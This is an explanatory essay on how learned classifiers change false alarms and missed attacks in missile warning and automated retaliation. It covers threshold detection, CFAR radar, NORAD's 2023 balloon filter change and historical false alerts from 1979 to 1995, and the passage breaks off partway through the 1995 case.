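# How Machine Learning Classifiers Change False Alarms and Missed Attacks in Automated Warning and Retaliation

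## Missile warning, false alarms and automated retaliation

Missile warning systems detect missile launches and report them to people who can respond. The United States and Russia run the largest ones, which are networks of satellites, radars and command posts developed during the Cold War. China is building its own. Some warnings go to soldiers and civilians who need to take shelter, or to crews who can shoot the missile down. Others go to the leaders of nuclear-armed states, who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before the warheads arrive.

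A missile warning system can report an attack when there is none (a false alarm) or miss a real one. For decades, these systems used threshold detectors, which raise an alarm when a signal crosses a level that engineers set. Engineers are now adding learned classifiers, programs that derive their own rule from labelled examples of past events. This changes which errors occur and how much people can know about them beforehand. The change matters most for automated retaliation, a response that a machine starts, wholly or partly, once warning conditions are met.

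### From launch to decision

The warning chain is the series of steps from a sensor reading to a decision to respond: detection, tracking, classification, assessment and decision. Most public information is about the American chain.

If a country fires an intercontinental missile at the United States, satellites in high orbit detect the intense infrared light from its exhaust plume while the engines burn. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, writes that this happens within seconds, while Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, say more loosely that it happens within minutes. Software on the ground joins successive readings into a track, an estimate of the object's path and speed. Space Systems Command, the procurement arm of the US Space Force, expects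 a new framework for this software, called FORGE, to support the main warning squadron by early 2027.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, set out its procedure for detecting and classifying missile launches in a 2011 instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the instruction from a partly redacted copy. Newer rules may have replaced it. Under the instruction, detection means picking out a launch against a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. "Discrimination" means using features such as location and heading to sort launches that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not.

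Once a missile rises over the horizon, radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track it independently of the satellites. Their confirmation satisfies dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensors that work on different physical principles confirm an attack. The usual example is infrared satellites and radars, as in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Sunlight on clouds can produce an infrared signal like that of burning engines, as it did on Soviet satellites in 1983, but sunlight doesn't produce a radar echo.

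Accounts differ on how early in the warning process two independent sensor systems must have detected a threat. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the United States issues an alert only after both have done so. Under the STRATCOM instruction, a sensor site could notify command centres as soon as a signal resembled a launch. These accounts can both be true if one sensor is enough for a first report but a second is needed to judge that an attack is under way. In that case, a false alert can reach a command centre before anyone can check it against radar data.

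Staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, then assess the readings in light of what intelligence agencies know about the political situation and pass their assessment up to the president. According to the Department of Defense, advisers in a crisis brief the president on the chance that nuclear weapons would achieve their objectives and on the diplomatic and legal consequences.

There is little time to assess a missile warning and decide how to respond. Sankaran puts missile flight times between eight and 35 minutes. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a 30-minute window and subtracts five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. The same subtraction leaves three minutes if the flight takes eight.

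Software already does much of the classifying in missile warning. Saltini and colleagues describe software that raises and grades an initial alert when the data exceed preset thresholds, such as those for a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Other programs match satellite detections to radar tracks, compute where and when each weapon will land, and check the tracks against intelligence databases to assess whether the alert is genuine. Learned classifiers are being introduced at the same steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software in development that estimates whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, and a Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data by machine.

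People still assess warnings and decide how to respond, and Saltini and colleagues stress that none of these systems makes a launch decision. But after a human gives the order, pre-programmed software composes the authenticated message that carries it to the forces. Automation already operates before and after the human judgement, so a machine could declare that an attack is under way, or it could go further and order the response.

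### Four outcomes and three kinds of error

At any moment an attack is either under way or not, and the system either reports one or stays silent.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| System reports an attack | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| System reports nothing | Missed attack | Correct silence |

A more sensitive detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. STRATCOM's instruction treats the balance between these errors as adjustable and states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

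A false alarm can also occur when the sensors correctly detect a rocket that turns out to be a test or a satellite launch. They may also track a real attack that is not nuclear. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that a strike is unambiguously nuclear only because of what happens when the missile arrives.

Public discussion often conflates three errors that occur at very different stages between detection and launch. A false track is a sensor track that looks like a missile's but is not. A false alert is a mistaken report that operators or software pass to a command centre. A false launch is a weapon fired in response to an attack that never happened.

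The best-known American figures on false tracks come from *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), which reported that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 "false alarms" for every real event. Despite that term, these are tracks that operators examine and discard, not warnings that reach the president. The figures imply about five real events a month, yet Hayes cites a count of six to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites. The two sources must be counting different things.

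False alerts are much rarer than false tracks, and the public knows less about them. The American system used to pass doubtful events through a series of conferences, each involving more senior people. In the figures that Hayes reproduces from a 1985 naval thesis, only six events reached a threat assessment conference. Hayes found no comparable public data for today, and nobody can work out the number of false alerts from the number of false tracks. A program that deletes most false tracks reduces operators' work, but it may barely change the number of false alerts, because the unusual signals that get past the later checks may also get past the program.

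As for false launches, there has never been one with a nuclear weapon. Their expected number is a product:

false launches per year = false alerts per year × chance that a false alert leads to a launch

The second factor depends on the people and procedures above the warning system. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, divides the president's choice into four cases that correspond to those in the table. He considers two of them disasters. In one, the attack is real but doubt stops the president from responding. In the other, there is no attack and the president launches anyway. He thinks that time pressure, and the belief that the only options are to launch immediately or do nothing, make both disasters more likely than people who have never rehearsed the decision assume.

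### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, and an article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks gives his definition. Planners call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, terms used in a 2024 paper for the Atlantic Council. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, waiting for radar to confirm what a satellite has detected guards against a mistaken launch but leaves a leader less time to respond to a real attack.

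Launch on warning settles the conflict largely in favour of "always". A state with this policy fires its own missiles after its sensors indicate an attack and before the warheads land. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted a version called launch under attack in 1979 because it feared that thousands of Soviet missiles would destroy American ones in their silos. China seems to be moving the same way. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that Chinese radars and infrared satellites are meant to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike can detonate.

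Some analysts dispute that "always" requires this much haste. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair, a former launch officer in an underground centre in Montana, argued for removing launch on warning from the president's options and putting the money and effort into a command system that could survive an attack and then retaliate. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. They favour Winnefeld's alternative, "decide under attack", in which the president can order a delayed strike that goes ahead even if he dies and that he can cancel if the warning proves false. This protects against a false alarm only if the cancellation gets through, and an adversary who could fake a signal across several systems and then cut communications would block it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think alternative channels would make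 it hard to exploit.

Automated retaliation goes further than launch on warning in favoring "always" over "never". It strengthens "always" because no leader has to be alive, reachable or persuaded, so an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leadership first. But it weakens "never". In the product above, a human decision keeps the second factor below one, because somebody may doubt the alert, ask for another reading or refuse to launch. If a machine launches whenever its conditions hold, that factor is one for every false alert that meets them, and the rate of mistaken launches equals the rate of such alerts.

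Designers can make a mistaken launch less likely by requiring additional conditions, such as a detected nuclear explosion or lost contact with the capital. But the system can fail to detect any of these conditions during a real attack, so automation does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. No state is publicly known to have fully automated the launch decision, although the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. The United States has undertaken to keep a human "in the loop".

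The second factor can also approach one without any decision to automate. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems." If that is all a president can do in the time available, a human launch differs less from an automatic one than it appears to.

### The error profile

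A warning system's error profile describes how often the system errs, whether its errors are false alarms or missed attacks, under which conditions they occur, with what confidence the system makes them, and whether other sensors err at the same time. A single false-alarm rate describes the system's failures poorly because it omits most of this information.

Two hypothetical warning systems each raise one false alert a year. The first does so on quiet days, with a low score and nothing on radar. The second does so only in a crisis, while the other side is moving its forces, and it reports near-certainty while a second sensor agrees. Only the second is likely to start a war. Timing, score and sensor agreement matter even more with automated retaliation, because the machine's conditions for firing will usually be some combination of a high score and agreement from a second sensor.

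Defence against conventional aircraft and missiles shares much of its equipment with nuclear warning, including the infrared satellites that watch for intercontinental launches, but it has to handle far more launches. A nuclear warning centre may see a handful in a shift, none of them threatening, while wars such as the one in Ukraine can produce hundreds in a day. Because flight times are also shorter, regional commanders put speed ahead of certainty and tolerate more false reports, a policy the STRATCOM instruction calls "assured" warning. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a regional warning message. In a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one, which can weaken the safeguard against accidental release when the message is most likely to be acted on.

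An error in conventional defence does less harm than one in nuclear warning. It usually sends people to shelters needlessly, though it can be lethal. Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. An army can investigate even an error this serious and change the system before the next one. Conventional defences also handle enough events for their users to count both false alarms and missed attacks.

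No country with a warning system has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so nobody has an observed rate of missed attacks. False alarms do have a record, made up of a great many false tracks and a few serious false alerts, nearly all from threshold detectors whose rules an engineer could read. Learned classifiers could make false-alarm rates easier to estimate, because their builders can run them against large archives of old tracks and count the mistakes. They could also make the existing record worthless as a guide, because, as Messmer notes, it is difficult to see how a neural network (the most common kind of learned classifier) reaches its decision, and little data from nuclear crises exists to train one on. Whether anyone could credibly estimate the risk that an automated system would retaliate when there had been no attack depends on whether classifiers make false-alarm rates easier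 or harder to estimate.

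## Fixed thresholds and learned classifiers

A threshold detector measures a quantity such as the brightness of an infrared spot. Heat in the electronics, changes in the background and the satellite's movement make this quantity fluctuate even when there is nothing to detect. Engineers call these fluctuations noise. False alarms and missed attacks both occur because the strongest noise exceeds the weakest real signals.

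Suppose that readings of noise and of missiles both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that noise averages 0 while a missile averages 4. With the threshold at 3, about 0.13% of noise readings cross it and cause false alarms, and about 16% of missile readings fall below it and are missed. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the misses to about 2.3% but raises the false alarms to the same rate.

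| Threshold | Noise readings that raise an alarm | Missile readings that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 84% |

These rates are per reading, and a detector that takes one reading every second takes about 31.5 million a year. At a threshold of 3, it would raise more than 100 false alarms a day. To cut that to one a year, the engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 5.4, where the detector would miss 92% of individual readings of a missile.

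Designers get around this by combining readings. If the detector averages four successive readings, the noise in the average is half as large, while a missile still averages 4. A threshold of 2 then gives a false alarm rate and a missed attack rate of only about 0.003% each. This works only if the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. Sunlight on a cloud can last for many readings, so averaging does not remove it. The calculation also assumes that the noise follows the bell curve even five standard deviations from its average, but real noise often produces extreme values more often than the curve predicts.

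Engineers plot these trade-offs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name from work on radar receivers in the 1940s. The curve shows the detection rate (the share of real signals that the detector reports) against the false-alarm rate, with one point for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better measurement. If missile readings averaged 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would still give 0.13% false alarms but miss only 2.3% of missile readings.

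Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen missile reading is higher than a randomly chosen noise reading. In the example the area is 99.8%, but the detector misses 92% of missile readings when its designers limit it to one false alarm a year. The area reflects performance at every threshold, while missile warning can use only the few thresholds where false alarms are rarest.

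### Thresholds that follow the clutter

A fixed level works badly for radar because the strength of unwanted echoes varies from place to place. Waves, rain, hills and birds all return such echoes, which engineers call clutter, and a level that suits a calm sea would raise constant alarms in a storm. Many radars therefore use the constant-false-alarm-rate method (CFAR), which resets the threshold to the local clutter. The radar's processor divides the area it covers into small cells and tests each one as follows:

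1. It measures the strength of the echo in the cell.
2. It skips the cells immediately beside it, because a strong target can spill over into them.
3. It averages the echoes in a set of cells further out, which gives an estimate of the local clutter.
4. It multiplies that average by a fixed factor and raises an alarm if the echo in the tested cell is stronger than the result.

The factor depends on the false-alarm rate that the designers want. In the simplest version, where the processor averages N cells and the designers accept a false-alarm probability P in each test, it is

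factor = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the factor is about 22. If the designers knew the clutter level exactly, about 14 would be enough. An echo has to be about 1.6 times as strong to raise an alarm because the processor estimates the clutter from so few cells.

CFAR keeps the false-alarm rate steady by letting the miss rate vary. When the clutter rises, the threshold rises with it, and the radar misses weak targets. The method also assumes that the neighbouring cells contain only clutter, which may not be true in a large attack. Suppose the clutter averages 1, so that the threshold is about 22, and two missiles each return an echo of 40. Either would raise an alarm alone. But if each missile is in one of the cells averaged to set the other's threshold, both thresholds rise to about 75 and the radar reports neither missile. Some versions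 of CFAR reduce this problem by ranking the neighbouring cells and using one from the upper middle of the list instead of the average. An engineer can work out such a failure from the rule itself, before anyone builds the radar.

### NORAD's filter change in February 2023

Armed forces seldom explain publicly how they have changed a warning threshold. NORAD's commanders did so in February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. American forces shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The threshold applied to slow objects in the air, not to missiles, but it worked in the same way as the thresholds described above.

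NORAD's radars ignore echoes from objects that move too slowly to be of interest. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, explained these "velocity gates" at a briefing on 12 February 2023 (Department of Defense, transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). He said that without them, operators would have far more information to deal with. FlightGlobal reported that filters for size and altitude also keep wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts.

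NORAD had not detected earlier Chinese balloons as they flew. "We did not detect those threats," VanHerck told reporters, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap*. Analysts reconstructed those flights only afterwards. At the 12 February briefing, a journalist asked why NORAD had not changed the gates in August 2022, after the administration had told Congress about the balloons. VanHerck replied that NORAD had not seen a need to. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, added that the 2023 balloon was different because it had crossed the whole country.

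Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, NORAD's deputy commander, described the change to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence on 17 February (*NDDN Committee Meeting*, 2023). He said NORAD had tuned its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had also worked on detecting cruise missiles. After the balloon appeared, its staff went back through the radar data and lowered the filter so that slower objects and those with weaker radar echoes would register. Pelletier said this risked more false contacts, since a radar can pick up birds or dust in the wind.

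Over the next few days NORAD detected three more objects, and American fighters shot them down over Alaska on 10 February, Yukon on 11 February and Lake Huron on 12 February. Dalton said the new radar settings "may at least partly explain the increase" in detections, VanHerck also mentioned a heightened state of alert, and Pelletier thought the adjustment had "probably" made the detections possible. Because NORAD changed its filters and its level of attention at the same time, nobody can separate the two effects. VanHerck did not give the old or new settings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more false contacts to expect.

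The White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), a speech given on 16 February, supports the view that detections rose because the radars had changed, not because more objects were flying. Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects and added, "We're now just seeing more of them." Intelligence agencies thought that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Footage of the Lake Huron object, released in 2026, fits that assessment. The War Zone's *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s* (2026) describes the object as roughly spherical, with a line hanging below it.

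The objects were real, and VanHerck judged throughout that they posed no military threat, so these were not false alarms in the sense of mistaken reports of an attack. The difficulty came after detection. Lowering the filter passed on objects that NORAD could detect but not classify, and the government then had to decide what to do with them. Biden ordered them shot down because they were a hazard to airliners and might be used for spying, and only afterwards asked for sharper rules to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones.

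The military had nearly 22 hours to look for the third object before shooting it down, but a nuclear alert would allow only minutes. According to the Department of Defense's *Efforts Underway to Recover Object Downed Over Lake Huron*, radars first picked up the object at 4:45 in the afternoon and a missile brought it down at 2:42 the next day. In between, fighters searched for it without success and the radar operators lost its track.

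At a Senate hearing that April, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that opening the filters "can overload the real-time analytic process", though she still wanted access to the data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023). A tool that could sort the extra contacts automatically would make it easier to keep the data without overloading the process, and this is one of the main attractions of learned classifiers.

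### Training a classifier

Speed alone cannot separate a drifting balloon from a flock of birds, so an analyst would also consider the object's altitude, size, path and how steady its echo is. Engineers could write a rule for each of these. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that nuclear operations have used systems of hand-written if-then rules for decades. Such systems are often reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones. In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, a master's thesis, US Navy lieutenant Falcone (2019) argues that designers cannot anticipate every condition, and that writing rules for all of them would be impractical even if they could.

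A learned classifier instead fits its rule to past cases. Its designers can give it features, which are measurements that experts consider relevant, such as peak brightness, burn time, speed and heading. Or they can give raw sensor data, such as a sequence of infrared images, to a deep neural network, which extracts its own features in successive layers. The network may find patterns that no expert has thought of, but it needs a large amount of data, and its rule is much harder to understand.

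The designers then collect labelled examples, which are records of past events marked with the right answer, "missile" or "not missile". They set some aside for testing and use the rest for training.

The classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how much each input contributes to its output, start out arbitrary. For every training example, the classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "missile". A loss function converts the gap between the score and the label into a penalty. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer. If the event was a missile, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9, 0.7 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average penalty, then repeats this step many times. Designers can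 also penalize one kind of error more than the other. If they penalize a missed missile 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, training will raise the scores of doubtful events.

The numerical example shows what there is to gain. Suppose the detector also measures how long the bright spot lasts. On a suitable scale, this averages 0 for noise and 3 for missiles, again with a standard deviation of 1, and its fluctuations are unrelated to those in brightness. With enough examples, training would produce a score that rises with

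4 × brightness + 3 × duration

This combination separates the averages for missiles and noise by five standard deviations, compared with four for brightness alone. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the false alarm and missed missile rates are each about 0.6%, instead of 2.3%.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among rules that use the same measurements and have the same false-alarm rate, the one that misses the fewest missiles raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if a missile is present than if none is. Engineers who know how noise and missile signals behave can calculate this ratio directly. When they don't know this, a learned classifier in effect estimates the ratio from examples.

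So designers still set a threshold, but they apply it to the classifier's score instead of the sensor reading. In the example with brightness alone, a reading of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 55, and a well-trained classifier that had seen equal numbers of missiles and non-missiles would give it a score of about 98%. An alarm set at that score goes off for the same readings as one set at a brightness of 3, so it has the same 0.13% false alarms and 16% misses. Someone still has to choose the level, and a lower one still produces more false alarms.

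The 98% score depends on the mix of examples in the training set as well as on the event, so it is not the probability that a missile is there. If the training set had contained a thousand non-missiles for every missile, the same reading would have scored about 5%. Designers have to check separately whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right.

Unlike NORAD's speed gate, a classifier would not have had to rely on speed alone, so in 2023 it could have considered slow objects without reporting every bird. But NORAD would have found a classifier harder to adjust. Staff could change the gate to admit slow objects in particular, and Pelletier could say which false contacts to expect as a result. Lowering the threshold on a classifier's score admits whichever events have the next highest scores. If training had given slow objects scores near zero,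 they would have stayed hidden until the threshold was low enough to let through almost everything else.

Engineers would have had to retrain the classifier with examples of balloons. At that point NORAD had one balloon it had observed at length and some reconstructions from older data. Retraining can also change how a classifier scores other events, so the engineers would have had to check that it still recognised bombers and cruise missiles. A classifier placed after the gates would not have helped, because it would never have received the balloon's echoes.

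### Where the examples come from

Falcone's thesis illustrates training with a program that looks for cancer in medical images. The program learns from patients whose diagnoses doctors already know and, according to Falcone, becomes more reliable as it meets more cases. The comparison holds for recognising a missile, because satellites record plenty of genuine launches, from tests and regional wars, that a classifier can learn from. It is much weaker for recognising whether an attack is under way, which matters most to a nuclear-armed government, because there are no recordings of a nuclear raid to match the many thousands of confirmed cancers that hospitals have.

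The attack examples therefore have to come from tests and simulation. Tests provide real signals from real missiles, but states usually launch them one or a few at a time, along established routes and often after giving notice. A raid might involve hundreds of missiles, with decoys and jamming, from places where none has been launched before. Software can simulate such a raid by calculating how the engine plumes would look, how the missiles would fly, and what each sensor would record. The result depends on what the programmers assume about an enemy's weapons and tactics. A classifier trained on the output will learn any mistakes in those assumptions, and testing it on more output from the same simulator will not reveal them.

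If every attack in the training set is simulated and every harmless event is real, a classifier can learn to tell them apart by quirks of the simulator, such as unusually clean noise. It could score almost 100% in tests this way, but it might give a real attack a low score in operation, where all signals are real. Designers can reduce the risk by inserting simulated missiles into real background recordings and by simulating harmless events as well, but traces of the simulator may remain.

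Harmless events are much easier to collect, but the record of them is uneven. Sean Kirkpatrick, who then directed the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its reports show a heavy "collection bias", clustering at the altitudes and in the places where the military has sensors and aircraft. A classifier trained on such an archive will have few examples from anywhere else. Some of the labels are also doubtful. VanHerck told reporters that NORAD had sent fighters after radar tracks for years without finding anything. It attributed some of these tracks to birds and some to weather, and could not explain others. Somebody would have to decide whether to label them harmless, leave them out or treat them as unknown, and each choice would move the boundary that the classifier learns.

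Even a large and accurate training set may not determine how a classifier treats new events, because many different rules can fit the examples equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Suppose every missile in an archive burned brightly and for a long time, while every harmless event was dim and short. A classifier that used only brightness would classify every example correctly, and so would one that used only duration. But if a meteor exploded in a brilliant two-second flash, the brightness classifier would report a missile and the duration classifier would not. If a missile had a powerful, fast-burning engine, the brightness classifier would detect it and the duration classifier would miss it.

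Test results would give the designers of these two classifiers no reason to prefer either one, and with a large neural network they might not know which they had. Training the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, can produce versions that perform equally well in testing but differ on unfamiliar inputs. If a machine could retaliate based on such a network's score, its response to the meteor might depend on those random starting weights. Underspecification matters most under distribution shift, when the events a classifier has to score in use differ from its training data, as a first nuclear attack almost certainly would.

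Threshold detectors can still produce unexpected false alarms. The 0.13% in the example accounts only for random noise, not for how often sunlight, a rocket launch or a faulty component will push a reading over the threshold. But an engineer who knows the rule can often work out whether a proposed event would cross the threshold without ever having recorded one. For a neural network, the engineer generally has to obtain or simulate the event and run it through the program.

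The table compares a threshold detector with a neural network trained on raw sensor data. A classifier with only two or three inputs, like the one that combines brightness and duration, would be nearly as easy to inspect as a threshold.

| | Threshold detector | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that has to cross the threshold | A physical measurement, such as brightness or speed | A score that the program computes from many inputs |
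| Origin of the rule | Engineers write it | Training fits it to labelled examples |
| Evidence about error rates | Calculation from a model of the noise, checked against records | Counts of mistakes on examples held back from training |
| Adjustment to a new kind of object | Engineers change the relevant filter | Engineers find or simulate examples, retrain and test again |
| Response to an unfamiliar event | Engineers can often work it out from the rule | Engineers usually have to run the event through the program, and equally accurate versions may disagree |

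## What caused the false alarms of the threshold era

A learned classifier can correct only errors in the data it receives. For example, one that scores sensor readings cannot correct a fault in the computers that pass on the results. The table lists four false alarms of nuclear attack and one error in conventional air defence that killed people.

| Case | What was really there | Where the error arose |
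|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Nothing | Data handling: test data reached live screens |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Nothing | Data handling: a chip altered messages |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Detection |
| Russian radars, January 1995 | A research rocket | Interpretation of a real launch |
| Patriot batteries, March and April 2003 | Friendly aircraft | Classification |

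### A simulated raid on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a Soviet missile attack, although no sensor had detected any missiles. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). This corrects the best-known account, repeated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), that somebody loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, also blamed test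 data in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The computers displayed a raid because the data they received showed one, not because a threshold had been set too low. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him on board. Officers discovered the error when they checked the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

A learned classifier that scored satellite readings would have made no difference, because the simulated raid entered the system after that stage. One that scored the combined data could have made matters worse, because it would have learned what a raid looks like from simulations and would probably have given this one a high score. NORAD responded by building a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

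### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes what followed.

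At about 2:26 in the morning, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The rule was an instruction to the duty officer, who had to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of a missile attack, so the threshold was in effect one missile. The crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

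Officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Strategic Air Command could check the sensors itself because the satellites and the coastal radars sent it data directly. NORAD's own staff had no display showing what their computers were sending out.

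The chip was in a multiplexer, a device that put NORAD's finished results into messages for transmission. Even a perfect classifier could not have helped, because the chip could have changed the classifier's correct answer of zero missiles to 2 or 200 afterwards. The system had no check on the messages, so NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, which attaches to each message a number calculated from its contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the message changed on the way. This check needs no training examples and works on messages that nobody has seen before. NORAD also stopped using the attack message format to test its communication lines.

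The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defense secretary to President Carter, reports that NORAD installed a program after the 3 June error to recognise that particular fault. The program did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and they called the order to the bomber crews prudent. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack. The senators were more worried about missing a real attack, and asked whether operators busy tracing false data could have dealt with one that arrived at the same time.

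### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Soviet early-warning satellites, called Oko, watched American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. From that angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

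Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in line at the time of the false alarm. Near the equinox, high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's detectors, where it would have looked like the glow of a rocket plume. The explanation remains a guess, though it fits the changes Soviet engineers made afterwards.

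The exact rule that triggered the Soviet alarm is not public. American satellites of the same era filtered out the slowly changing part of the background and reported anything left that exceeded a preset threshold. Processing then compared each spot with readings taken ten seconds earlier and later, because a missile would have moved in that time and most natural signals would barely have moved. If the Soviet system worked similarly, an intense enough reflection would have exceeded the threshold just as a missile's plume would.

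The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of the launches and reported that the alarm was false. He also reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles, an assumption that another officer might not have made. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes further barriers to a launch. If senior officers had accepted the alarm, the Soviet leaders would have held a conference call and could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order.

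A learned classifier could have helped more with this alarm than with the other three nuclear alarms. Sunlight reflected off a cloud differs slightly from a climbing rocket, and a program trained on enough reflections might have detected the difference. But the Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its warning system only that year, so it may have had few recordings of such reflections to train on. A classifier trained without them might well have scored the reflection as a likely launch, because a launch also appears as a very bright spot over a missile field.

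Once engineers knew the cause, they could deal with it without machine learning, by changing the hardware and software to filter out such events. From 1984 they also seem to have kept another satellite over the Atlantic, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. Because the Sun's position is predictable, engineers can work out when reflections might cause false alarms over each missile field. A classifier retrained on that night's data would have had only five false launches to learn from, all over one base, and might not have recognised reflections elsewhere. It might also have learned to give low scores to bright spots over Malmstrom at that time of year, including real launches.

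How much a classifier could learn would also depend on which data the operators had kept. Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, and Forden and colleagues think this gave Russia an enviable record of natural infrared events. American satellites processed their data on board and transmitted only about 0.5 per cent of it. A classifier trained on the American transmissions would have had examples of signals that crossed the threshold but almost no examples of the background that stayed below it.

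### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Russian radars detected it correctly. Scientists had launched many rockets from the island before, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, had a different configuration.

The rocket's third stage burned out before it came into the radars' view, then coasted up behind the fourth. The speed and spacing of the two resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile and its discarded first stage. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would. Russia has never released official details, but Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected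 these features.

The rocket was heading away from Russia, so it could not have been aimed at Moscow. But it crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to the city. A Trident there could have carried warheads meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack. President Yeltsin helped assess the warning, and the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

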